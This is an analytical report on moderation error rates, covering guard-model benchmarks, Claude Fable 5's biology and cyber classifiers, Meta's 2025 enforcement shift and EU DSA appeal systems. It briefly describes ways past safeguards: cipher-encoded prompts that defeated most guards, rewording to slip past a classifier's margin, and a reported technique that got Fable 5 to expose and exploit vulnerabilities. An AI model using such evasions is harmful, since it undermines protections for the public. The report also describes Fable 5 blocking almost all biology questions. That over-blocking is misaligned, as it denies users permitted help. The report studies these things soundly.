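Many developers of guard models report only an F1 score, which doesn't show the balance between over-blocking and under-blocking. Suppose a test has 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. One guard misses 5 harmful prompts and blocks 25 harmless ones, while another misses 20 and blocks 5. Both have an F1 of about 86 percent, but the first would block too many harmless prompts for a homework helper, and the second would miss too many harmful ones to screen for weapons requests.

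The table therefore gives both rates. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that a guard passed, or 100 percent minus recall.

| Test | Guard | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE, prompts | PolyGuard-8B | 9.1% | 9.6% |
| TRACE, replies | YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 14.8% | 10.6% |
| TRACE, reasoning | YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 15.8% | 13.7% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro comparison | Median of 35 guards | 22.7% | 22.2% |
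| HiveTraceGuard-Pro comparison | HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 26.8% | 15.6% |
| XSTest | ARBITER | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| XSTest | LR-GUARD | 4.0% | 4.5% |

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, and on the replies and reasoning that four models produced. A model's reasoning, the text it writes while working towards its answer, can contain dangerous details even when the final answer is a refusal. The guards in the table had the best balance between the two errors. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 2 mostly over-blocked, while Llama Guard 4, WildGuard and the small version of gpt-oss-safeguard mostly under-blocked. Encoding a request in a simple cipher defeated nearly all the guards, and PolyGuard-8B's F1 on prompts fell from 91 to 5 percent.

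PolyGuard-8B's precision on TRACE prompts was 92 percent, but 57 percent of those prompts were harmful. With the same error rates on a service where one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, its precision would be about 1 percent. The test may also be easier than real traffic. Its harmful prompts came from a collection of attacks and its harmless ones from ordinary chats, so a guard could partly rely on differences in style to tell them apart.

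The comparison by Oblakov and colleagues is the broadest of the three, covering 44 datasets, although the team was also evaluating its own product. Its model, HiveTraceGuard-Pro, misses less harmful content than the median guard but over-blocks more. The figures vary widely between datasets. HiveTraceGuard-Pro wrongly flagged 1.6 percent of ordinary Russian requests, but it flagged 40 of 71 safe replies in a small set that the team had held back until the end. On another dataset, the guard with the highest score, 96.0, flagged every harmless item.

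XSTest tests whether guards react to alarming words instead of meaning. It has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, according to *Safety for Whom?* (2026). A safe prompt might ask how to "kill" a computer process, and a similar unsafe one would involve real violence. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) compared their fast guard, LR-GUARD, with ARBITER, the slower model used to train it. Converted to counts, the percentages in the table show that LR-GUARD blocked two fewer safe prompts than ARBITER and missed three more unsafe ones. These differences are too small to favor either model, so speed is the only basis for choosing between them.

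A low false-positive rate on XSTest doesn't guarantee a low rate on other datasets. The same version of LR-GUARD wrongly flagged 6 percent of safe prompts in WildGuardMix, the dataset it was trained on, and 40 percent in Aegis 2.0. A model that refuses no safe prompts may still under-block. The model in *IndicGuard* (2026) refused none of XSTest's safe prompts but complied with about 41 percent of the unsafe ones.

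Tests like XSTest collect difficult cases on purpose, so they usually exaggerate how often a guard wrongly flags ordinary users' prompts. *PGuard* (2026) reports that most versions of its guard wrongly flagged about 14 or 15 percent of prompts on two over-blocking tests, but on average only 4 to 5 percent of harmless real-world queries. That is still one query in 20 to 25, whereas Anthropic's weapons filter, which had a far narrower job, refused one in 2,000.

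Some of these apparent errors may not be mistakes. On one set of Russian replies, the median guard in the HiveTraceGuard-Pro comparison flagged 90.5 percent of the items labelled harmless. The labels probably follow a more permissive rule than the guards do, although nearly all the guards could be wrong in the same way. In TRACE, three language models voted on most of the labels. Wu and colleagues count it as a mistake that gpt-oss-safeguard flagged a general overview of investment products as unqualified financial advice, but a bank's compliance department might want that flag.

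Labels can also be plainly wrong. OR-Bench, a popular test of over-blocking, uses language models to filter harmful prompts out of its "safe" set. *DDOR* (2026), which proposes a rival method, checked the filter against the judgement of three experts and found that it let through 28 percent of the harmful prompts. That is a share of the harmful prompts, not of OR-Bench as a whole. A guard that correctly flags one of the prompts let through is marked as having made a false positive. XSTest's labels seem more reliable. *CourtGuard* (2026) attributes disagreements with them to ambiguous prompts, such as questions about whether some information is private, or to judges that are too quick to call a prompt harmful.

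### Claude Fable 5 and biology

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with a very low threshold for triggering safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) told developers that the safeguards were "deliberately conservative" and that the older Claude Opus 4.8 would handle every topic related to these two subjects.

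*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains why the company released Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. The model could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, and Anthropic's tests suggested that it could give real help to someone developing a weapon. Dangerous and beneficial work can also look alike. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Anthropic had not yet built a classifier that could draw these distinctions well, and the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

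Anthropic also over-blocked because attackers reword their requests until they look harmless, whereas the threshold rule assumes that nobody is manipulating the score. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are probably benign. An attacker who fools the classifier slightly gets an answer from inside the margin, which is unlikely to be dangerous, and needs a better attack to get past the margin.

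*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that two independent testing companies soon measured the effect. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions. Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8 percent of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions.

How much this over-blocking hurt users depended on the fallback. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 56 percent when Vals AI counted them as failures. For someone with a question like those, over-blocking did very little harm as long as the fallback worked. But developers using Anthropic's programming interface had to switch the fallback on in every request. Those who didn't got a refusal, so over-blocking hurt them much more.

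The US government then intervened over the other subject, cybersecurity, after Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one. On June 12 the government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until July 1. Anthropic's own tests found that several weaker models could do the same things, so by its account failing to block these requests had done little direct harm. But Anthropic had lost more than two weeks of sales, and it trained a stricter classifier as a result. The new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests.

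On August 7 Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe permitted uses in detail, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent. Fable 5 could now explain lab results and symptoms, teach biology and help health professionals with more clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

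Anthropic disclosed almost nothing about how much harmful content its classifiers miss. It said it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but it gave no miss rate for either version, so "generally" could mean a few misses or many. Suppose the old classifier diverted 1,000 requests and the new one diverts 150. The 850 that now get through might all be harmless, or a few might be harmful, and the reduction would be 85 percent in both cases.

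The figure also combines several changes. Anthropic expanded the list of permitted uses, says it improved the classifier's ability to tell harmless requests from risky ones, and illustrates the update with a boundary that has moved to let more through. The first two changes could reduce over-blocking without letting through anything dangerous. The third can't reliably do that, because a smaller safety margin leaves less room for error. The original classifier blocked nearly everything, so most of the questions it now allows were probably harmless, and the change looks sensible. But outsiders can't check the more important point, which is whether dangerous requests are still blocked.

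Anthropic had published attack-test results for its earlier weapons filter, so it could have given a comparable figure for this one, though it may not want to tell attackers how often they can expect to succeed. It has started a verification programme that gives life science professionals access to some models with more permissive biology safeguards. Verification lowers the estimated probability of harm, so a verified researcher's question can fall below the blocking threshold even if the same question from a stranger would not.

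### Meta's change of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced a move in the same direction on a much larger scale. Mark Zuckerberg said that its filters had been scanning for every kind of violation and wrongly removing too much content. Meta would now use them to look for illegal content and severe violations, and would generally wait for a user's report before acting on anything milder. It would also require much higher confidence before the filters removed a post. Zuckerberg called this a "tradeoff" and said, more plainly than companies usually do, that Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

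Meta supported the argument with an estimate for December 2024, when it was removing millions of pieces of content a day. Excluding action against large spam attacks, one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes, a precision of 80 to 90 percent. To improve precision, Meta raised thresholds, switched off the automated systems that made too many mistakes, gave other classifiers more information and sometimes required several layers of review. It kept looking for bullying aimed at teenagers and hiding it from them, which implies that it considers a miss more harmful when the reader is young.

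Its later reports give these figures:

| Period | Mistakes | Prevalence of violations |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | US mistakes down by half | Bullying on Facebook up from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%; violent and graphic content up from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | US mistakes down by more than 75% since the effort began | – |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Precision above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, worldwide | Nudity and violent content up on both services, bullying up on Facebook |
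| First half of 2026 | Precision about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, worldwide | "Remained consistent", according to Meta |

The second row comes from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), the third from its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), and the last from its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*.

The number of mistakes almost certainly fell, but the 75 percent figure is less impressive than it looks, because a platform that removes less will make fewer mistakes even if its judgement stays the same. Removals did fall. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, the lowest number since 2018. If US precision rose from 85 to 91 percent, the share of removals that were mistakes would fall from 15 to 9 percent,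 a drop of 40 percent. To reduce the number of mistakes by 75 percent, Meta would also have had to cut its removals by more than half.

The precision figures are more informative, and they suggest a modest improvement on the 80 to 90 percent of December 2024. Meta also says it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. But people posted hundreds of billions of times that quarter, so even 0.05 percent would be at least 100 million wrongful removals.

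Meta doesn't publish recall in these reports, so prevalence is the closest available proxy for what it misses. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose by roughly 30 to 50 percent in early 2025, though the increase was small in absolute terms. Meta attributed it partly to more people sharing such content and partly to its own work on reducing mistakes, a trade-off Zuckerberg had predicted. It attributed the increases later that year largely to changes in how it trained reviewers and labelled the samples. That may be true, but comparing prevalence before and after those changes can't show whether users saw more abuse. The next reports will have a similar problem, because Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* announces that AI will help to measure prevalence.

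In the same announcement, Meta also loosened its hate speech policy, so posts that the new rules allow no longer count as violations. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, argues that Meta's stable figures therefore probably don't reflect what is happening on its platforms. This is the best objection to Meta's account. If the new rules permit 40 out of 100 hateful posts and all 100 stay up, measured prevalence falls by 40 percent even though users see the same posts.

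The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) warned two months after the announcement that Meta could stop enforcement in 97 percent of key areas, including hate speech and incitement to violence. This was a forecast of what the new policy might allow, and Meta's removal figures show that enforcement shrank but didn't stop. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, the group later reported that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. This is hard to reconcile with steady prevalence unless the two measures count different things. If the group counted comments that Meta's rules now permit, they could both be right, and the growth would come at least partly from the new rules rather than the higher threshold.

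Free-speech groups tend to judge Meta's changes to automated enforcement separately from its changes to what users may post. The American group FIRE welcomed the reduced role for automated flagging and the higher confidence threshold, because it says such systems will always produce false positives. EFF agreed that fewer automated mistakes would in theory mean less censorship, but it strongly condemned the parts of the policy that permitted more hate against vulnerable groups. Separating the two seems right, since someone can want Meta to be surer before it deletes a post and still object to what it now considers acceptable.

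By 2026 the complaints were again about too much removal. In July, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta's AI was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake. In November, *Meta-Beschäftigte werfen der KI-Moderation falsche Löschungen vor* (Dobler, 2026) reported that Meta's own employees had made similar complaints about wrongful removals. These reports are consistent with a precision of 91 or 92 percent, at which about one removal in 12 is wrong. Meta defines precision as the share of content removals that were correct, so the figure doesn't measure how often the company closes accounts by mistake.

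## Are people told about a decision, and can they contest it?

In the EU, a platform must give the user a reason when it removes or demotes a post, stops the post from earning money, or suspends an account. The user can complain to the platform, take the dispute to an independent body or go to court. In practice, many explanations are poor, some never arrive, and the independent bodies often have to decide without seeing the content.

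### What a notice has to contain

The notice required by Article 17 of the DSA is a statement of reasons. If a platform removes the photograph of the armed man under a terrorist group's flag, for example, it must tell the user what it has done and, where relevant, in which countries and for how long. It must name the rule the photograph breaks, explain why, and disclose whether software found the post or helped to decide the case. It must also explain how to challenge the decision. Platforms send a copy of each statement to a public EU database.

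The duty doesn't apply when a platform lacks the person's contact details or when the content is deceptive bulk advertising.

Article 16 also gives rights to people who report illegal content. The platform must confirm that it received the report, tell them its decision, say whether it used software and explain how to challenge the outcome.

Many users find the reasons platforms give inadequate. According to heise online's *DSA Report*, the German regulator received 2,033 complaints about possible DSA violations in 2025, mainly about poorly explained account suspensions and opaque removals. Someone told only that their account broke "community standards" doesn't know which post was at issue, so they can't argue that it was a joke.

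### Why demotion is hard to notice

A user will usually notice a missing post or a closed account even if the platform doesn't tell them. A demoted post looks normal to its author but reaches fewer people. If someone's posts usually get between 300 and 3,000 views, and the platform halves the reach of one that would have had 1,600, the author sees 800 views, which is within the usual range.

The DSA requires a platform to notify users when it demotes their posts for being illegal or breaking its terms and conditions. If the recommendation system ranks a post low because it predicts that few people will like it, the platform does not have to explain. The two cases look the same from outside, so users depend on the platform to tell them which one happened.

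The time limit for complaints starts when the platform informs the user. If the platform never tells a user about a demotion, the user therefore keeps the right to complain but has no reason to use it. Dispute bodies also have little experience with demotion. The body with the largest caseload described below began accepting disputes about it only in March 2026.

### Complaint, dispute body, court

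Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain to the platform about a moderation decision, free of charge. Both the author of a deleted post and a person whose report the platform rejected can complain. Micro and small enterprises are exempt, so a volunteer's forum doesn't have to provide a complaints system.

Software alone may make the original decision, but qualified staff must supervise the decision on a complaint. The regulation that the Council of the European Union published bars platforms from deciding complaints "solely on the basis of automated means". Software can still sort complaints and recommend answers. The regulation doesn't specify how closely a person must look at each complaint, so a reviewer who approves hundreds of recommendations an hour might satisfy its wording while defeating its purpose.

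*Rights without reach*, a test by HateAid, a German organisation that supports people facing online abuse, gives some reason to doubt that people review every complaint. In 2024, TikTok answered 76 percent of HateAid's complaints after exactly 30 minutes. X answered 88 percent within an hour over the whole test, although it says that people oversee every complaint. TikTok's regular timing suggests automation, but the company might also have released human decisions in batches.

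A user who loses can take the dispute to a certified body of their choice under Article 21. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in a very complex case. The platform must cooperate in good faith but doesn't have to follow the decision, and the user can go to court at any stage. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that there were eleven such bodies in September 2026, all free to users.

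Users need to know which body handles their kind of dispute. Appeals Centre Europe, based in Ireland, checks whether platforms followed their own rules, so it can't help someone who argues that a post is illegal. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026) opened in September to decide disputes about illegal content. Non-profit groups can also contest removals on a user's behalf, and Article 86 requires platforms to give those complaints priority, but EU DisinfoLab's *Trusted de-flaggers* reports that this right is poorly implemented.

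### Winning without a hearing

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were within its scope, and made 10,285 decisions. Users won 88 percent of these decisions, mostly by default. When a platform doesn't supply the content within 30 days, the Centre can decide for the user without judging whether the platform was right.

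The Centre examined the content in only 2,907 cases and overruled the platform in 59 percent of them. The table separates the main kinds of dispute. The default figures for removed posts and suspended accounts are estimates based on the Centre's totals.

| Dispute | Decided after seeing the content | Platform overruled in those cases | Decided by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform removed a post | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
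| Platform left a post up | Over 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| Platform suspended an account | Under 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |

People with suspended accounts have the most to lose and are the least likely to get a real review. The Centre asks platforms for the last post that led to the suspension, but Meta supplied it in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases. Platforms sometimes say they can't find the content, even when the user has provided all the agreed details. Some of this may be bad record-keeping rather than obstruction, but a company that suspends an account because of a post should be able to identify it.

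People choose which decisions to dispute, so the 59 percent doesn't measure how often platforms err overall. About two-thirds of the posts that platforms had left up and the Centre examined were reported as hate speech, and three campaigning organisations brought over 1,000 of the Centre's cases. Those organisations won 68 percent of the time, but the Centre knows of only a handful of their cases in which the platform then followed the Centre's decision.

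At User Rights, a dispute settlement body in Berlin, users also won less often in cases reviewed on the merits than they did overall. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that the body received 8,749 cases in 2025 and rejected 4,281 as inadmissible. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of concluded proceedings, but in 72.1 percent of those with a substantive legal review. In cases where it needed the platform to supply restricted content, it based 66 percent of its decisions on missing information, and users won nearly all of those.

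When complainants won at User Rights, some companies complied far more often than others. TikTok handled the content as the body recommended in almost 90 percent of cases, and Meta did so in about 13 percent. Counting early settlements, complainants got what they wanted in 69 percent of cases against TikTok and less than 7 percent against Meta.

Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for Tremau, which sells moderation software, so all of them benefit if platforms take dispute settlement seriously. The differences between companies are still hard to dismiss, since the same body handled both sets of cases. The *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, conducted externally for the European Commission, concluded in November 2026 that the mechanism was working and developing. It listed the exchange of case information and the implementation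 of decisions among the five main problems.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta created its own outside reviewer, the Oversight Board, before the DSA existed. The Board began taking cases in 2020 and selects a small number of disputes about Meta's decisions, looking for difficult or important ones. Its ruling on a particular post binds Meta, unlike a ruling under Article 21, but its policy recommendations don't. Because of how it selects cases, the share in which it overrules Meta doesn't reliably show how often Meta gets ordinary posts wrong.

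In 2021 the Oversight Board reviewed Meta's mistaken removal of an Instagram post about Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party. The Board recommended that Meta tell users whether a removal resulted from its own rules or a government's request. Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications* says the company responded by giving users more detail when it restricts a post after a government reports it as illegal.

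The case also revealed that when Meta moved to a new review system in 2018, it lost an internal exception that let people discuss Öcalan's prison conditions. Its reviewers then worked without the exception for about three years.

### People who wanted more removed

HateAid tested the system as a user who reports content. Between April 2024 and July 2025 it reported 301 posts and comments to Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. They included incitement to hatred, banned symbols, threats and criminal insults. Lawyers checked each item before HateAid reported it as illegal. When platforms refused to act, HateAid filed 134 internal complaints and took 50 cases to four dispute bodies.

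A simple report led to removal 44 percent of the time in 2024 and 47 percent in 2025. The success rate of complaints fell from 24 to 7 percent. After every available step, platforms had removed 57 percent of the material.

| Platform | Removed after report or complaint, 2024 | Removed after report or complaint, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 78% | 44% |
| Instagram | 52% | 40% |
| TikTok | 33% | 46% |
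| YouTube | 38% | 28% |
| X | About 74% | About 74% |

Facebook's fall coincided with Meta loosening its hate speech policy. That change shouldn't have affected illegal posts, but HateAid found that Facebook left up insults similar to ones it had removed the year before. X's first place is surprising because it had cut so much of its safety staff.

YouTube never announced a decision on 48 percent of the reports in 2024 and 34 percent in 2025. It also offered no complaint procedure for comments that people reported as illegal. On TikTok, 71 percent of the 2024 reports about coded abuse, such as insults spelled with emojis, got no decision for at least three months.

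The dispute bodies decided 25 of the 50 cases. They confirmed that the content was illegal in 20 of those, and the platform removed it in 13. ADROIT, in Malta, decided none of its 11 cases, and Austria's RTR decided one of 14, but 73 percent of the content in User Rights' cases was removed. The outcome therefore depended heavily on which body HateAid chose.

HateAid says its results aren't representative, and the yearly percentages for single platforms are based on small numbers. Its own lawyers decided what was illegal, and the line between a crude insult to a politician and a criminal one is often debatable. More importantly, the test contained no lawful posts, so a platform that deleted everything reported to it would have scored 100 percent. The missing decisions are stronger evidence against the platforms than the low removal rates, because Article 16 requires an answer whether or not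 the post is illegal.

*digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report* (INACH) found that in Slovakia, Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess ordinary users' reports of illegal content. TikTok took half an hour but left nearly 80 percent of the reported content up. When expert organisations reported content through their special channels, platforms removed over 85 percent of it.

Many people give up before they finish a report. On Facebook, HateAid needed at least 15 clicks to report a threat as illegal, but only five to report it as a breach of Facebook's rules. Users who take the shorter route may unknowingly give up the rights that come with a legal notice. On November 30, 2026, the European Commission made a set of commitments by Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out. Meta must make the legal reporting tool reachable in two clicks, down from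 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Easier forms should lead to more reports, but they won't improve the decisions Meta makes about them.

### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguards

An AI company can also restrict a user without telling them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it disclosed in the document describing the model that the model would give less effective help with some work on building advanced language models, such as designing AI chips or training infrastructure. Anthropic wrote that, unlike the fallback for biology questions, "these safeguards will not be visible to the user".

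Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, steer the model's internal activations, or use a small set of extra weights trained for the purpose. As with a demoted post, the user got something that looked normal and could not compare it with what they would otherwise have received.

Ready (2026) objected the same day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Ready runs a small travel app and trains some of its AI components himself. He wrote that if Claude gave him bad advice about one of them, he couldn't tell whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden restriction had taken effect. Anthropic estimated that the safeguards affected 0.03 percent of developers. But developers in that group wouldn't know they were affected, so they couldn't complain or show that the estimate was too low.

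Anthropic argued that a hidden safeguard can be narrower because, like the company's silent misuse flags, it doesn't show people which request to reword. The company therefore doesn't have to block as many similar but harmless requests.

This is a real advantage, but a hidden safeguard makes the answer worse immediately, while a silent flag leaves it unchanged during an investigation. An innocent developer may spend days acting on the worse answer. Secrecy also prevents the complaints that would help Anthropic discover that it had targeted too much. The argument for narrowness therefore depends on the company finding false positives without help from the people they affect.

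Anthropic apologised and made the intervention visible. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a flagged request about AI development in Claude's apps now normally goes to Claude Opus 5, the user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. To discourage people from probing this filter, Anthropic also charges for requests that the filter blocks before any output appears, so a developer can pay for a request that was blocked by mistake.

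Users are notified of a decision but have no right to appeal it. They can edit the request, use another model or send feedback, and Anthropic says that feedback helps it narrow the safeguards. On the page, Anthropic does not promise a decision on individual complaints or name an outside body that could review them.

### Can single cases correct the system?

In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues that appeals are the wrong place to look for accountability. In her view, lawyers have wrongly imagined moderation as a series of small trials, each with a post, a rule and a judge. Platforms make millions of decisions, and the important choices come earlier, when they set a threshold, decide how many reviewers should cover a language or design the ranking system. An appeal examines the result of those choices in one case without changing them.

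If a platform's threshold produces 2,100 wrongful removals a day, and 5 percent of affected users appeal and all win, the platform restores 105 posts. The same threshold then produces another 2,100 wrongful removals the next day. Users who don't know about a decision, or don't have time to fight it, are missing from the appeals. At the rate Elton reported for mid-2026, TikTok removes as many videos in about two minutes as Appeals Centre Europe examined posts in a year.

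Douek wants regulators to examine the system instead. Platforms would have to explain their plans, show how well those plans work, and separate the staff who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth or government relations. She warns that more elaborate appeals can make a platform look accountable while its larger failures continue.

One reply is that a platform owes redress to the person it wronged, even if this helps no one else. Someone who has lost an account with ten years of photographs is not helped by a lower error rate next quarter. This seems right, and it is compatible with most of what Douek says, just as a hospital has to reduce its infection rate and also treat the patients it has infected. The DSA gives individuals a right to complain and also requires very large services to assess the risks of their systems.

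Supporters of dispute settlement also claim that single cases can improve the system. The Öcalan case did so when one post led Meta to find an exception it had lost. Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms could use patterns in the decisions to adjust thresholds and retrain reviewers. An experiment also supports the claim. In a laboratory game from 2018 and 2019, described by Sullivan and colleagues, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec gave players a way to dispute moderation decisions, and the players acting as platforms became more accurate.

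The DSA dropped some of the game's rules. In the game, complainants paid a significant fee and got it back only if they won, in which case the platform also paid for the dispute. The platform had to obey the result. Under the DSA, the result isn't binding, platforms pay whether they win or lose, and dispute settlement bodies compete for users by charging them nothing. Sullivan and colleagues argue that this rewards quantity over quality. They work with a platform industry group that has an interest in fewer disputes, and a fee would put off some people with good cases. But they are right that the experiment can't show that a system with different incentives works.

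Platforms can save money by making fewer mistakes, so that fewer users open disputes, or by not telling users that the dispute bodies exist. In July 2025, Appeals Centre Europe and other dispute bodies asked TikTok to make information about them easier to find. TikTok expected to make changes by the end of the year, but it didn't reply when the bodies followed up in December.

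## How do platforms measure their own errors, and can the figures be checked?

A platform can estimate its precision by having experts review a random sample of the posts it removed. Recall is harder to estimate because the experts have to look for violations among the far larger number of posts the platform left up. Very large services in the EU now have to publish both figures, but they calculate them so differently that outsiders can't compare the results and can only partly check them.

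### Reviewing a sample of removals

Suppose a platform draws 1,000 removals at random and experts judge that 920 of them were correct. Its estimated precision is 92 percent, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000) = 0.017

The 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from about 90.3 to 93.7 percent. If the platform repeated the exercise many times, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true precision. The margin of error depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the total number of removals, so 1,000 reviews would be enough for a platform that removes ten million posts.

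Measuring errors takes more work when a platform wants separate figures for each language. Google publishes such figures for Google Maps, where people post reviews and photographs. Reviewers check a random sample of contributions, including ones that the software left up, and Google reports the share of decisions that were right. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) puts that share at 88 percent overall for the first half of 2025, with an interval of 81 to 92 percent. It was 94 percent for Greek and 72 percent for Maltese. A sample of about 130 items would give intervals this wide, which are narrow enough to show that the software handles Maltese worse than Greek, but too wide to rank French (88 percent) against German (89 percent).

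The interval accounts only for random sampling error. Google treats its reviewers' answers as correct, so their mistakes don't widen it. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who work at Meta, point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that the people who measure a moderation system usually share its rulebook, training and tools. For example, after Meta lost track of its exception for posts about Abdullah Öcalan's prison conditions, an expert who followed the remaining guidelines would have marked the wrongful removals as correct.

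Better reviewing can also change the figures. The measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent in late 2025, and Meta again gave reviewer training as the main reason. If the new labels are more accurate, the earlier reviewers missed about a third of the nudity in their samples.

### Looking for what the system missed

If 0.05 percent of the posts a platform leaves up break a rule, a random sample of 10,000 of them will contain five misses on average, but one sample might have two and another nine. If reviewers find five, the 95 percent interval for the average number in such a sample runs from 1.6 to 11.7. The table shows how this uncertainty affects recall if the platform left up 10 million posts and correctly removed 5,000.

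| | Misses per 10,000 posts | Misses among 10 million posts | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the interval | 1.6 | 1,600 | 76% |
| Best estimate | 5 | 5,000 | 50% |
| High end of the interval | 11.7 | 11,700 | 30% |

After 10,000 reviews, the platform knows only that it catches between 30 and 76 percent of violations. To estimate the number of misses to within 10 percent, reviewers would have to check about 770,000 posts to find about 384 misses. At 45 seconds a post, that would take about 9,600 hours.

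The platform can do better by using its classifier's scores to choose which posts to check. Suppose that 100,000 of the 10 million posts scored just below the threshold for removal, and that these contain 4,000 of the 5,000 misses. Reviewers check 2,000 posts from this group and 8,000 from the rest.

| Group | Posts | Misses | Posts reviewed | Misses found, on average | Posts each one stands for |
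|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 100,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 80 | 50 |
| All others | 9,900,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 0.8 | 1,238 |

The reviewers deliberately looked where violations were common, so the raw count of about 81 in 10,000 would greatly exaggerate the problem. To correct for this, the platform counts each miss as many times as the number of posts it stands for, which is 1 divided by its chance of selection:

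estimated misses = 80 × 50 + 0.8 × 1,238 ≈ 5,000

With the same number of reviews, the standard deviation of the estimate falls from about 2,200 posts to about 1,200. A purely random sample would need about 35,000 reviews to be as precise.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring posts. Nearly half the time, reviewers will find no misses among the 8,000 they check, and the estimate will be near 4,000. Each miss they find adds 1,238 to the estimate. This group includes coded insults that the classifier doesn't recognise, so the estimate is least precise for failures the platform doesn't know about.

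YouTube regularly samples views, sends the videos to reviewers and reports the share of views that went to videos breaking its rules, excluding spam. Google put this share at 0.10 to 0.12 percent in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.14 to 0.15 percent in the second. Sampling views gives more weight to the videos that most people see, which makes sense if the aim is to measure exposure. But the figure can rise either because YouTube catches less or because people upload more forbidden material. It also doesn't measure recall, and converting it into recall would require knowing how many views the removed videos would have had.

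### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the DSA requires all but the smallest services to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Article 42 requires very large platforms to break these down by official EU language. Neither article explains how to calculate them.

Google's 2025 report shows how much freedom this left. For Maps it gave accuracy from a random sample. For Search it gave the "typical precision" of its spam detection, about 99 percent, and for user reviews on Google Play the precision of its model at launch. For Google Shopping it gave the share of moderation actions that it later overturned on appeal, which was under 0.05 percent. That share was low mostly because people appealed against fewer than 0.07 percent of automated actions. Of the appeals that Google closed, 71 percent succeeded.

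*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common reporting template that services have had to follow since July 2025. Very large services must fill it in every six months, in a machine-readable format, and publish it within two months. They must report accuracy, precision and recall as numbers from 0 to 1, with separate rows for each type of classifier, and describe how they calculated them. They must also give some measure of exposure to forbidden content, such as its share of all views. Where possible, they should describe how error rates vary between groups, such as demographic categories.

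The template lists the right quantities but gives no formulas. A platform can choose which items to test, who decides the correct answers, and what counts as the full set of violations used to calculate recall. The instructions make recall harder to define by asking for it "for automatically removed content". Recall depends on the violations the system failed to remove, so if a platform looked only at content its software had removed, its recall would always be 100 percent.

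Agarwal and colleagues identify a similar gap in the meaning of "accuracy". A platform could estimate it by reviewing a sample of decisions, or report the share of decisions that nobody successfully appealed. The second method takes almost no effort, and a platform can improve the result by granting fewer appeals. The rules require a platform to disclose which method it used and the error rate it achieved, but not to set a target in advance.

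### The first standardised figures

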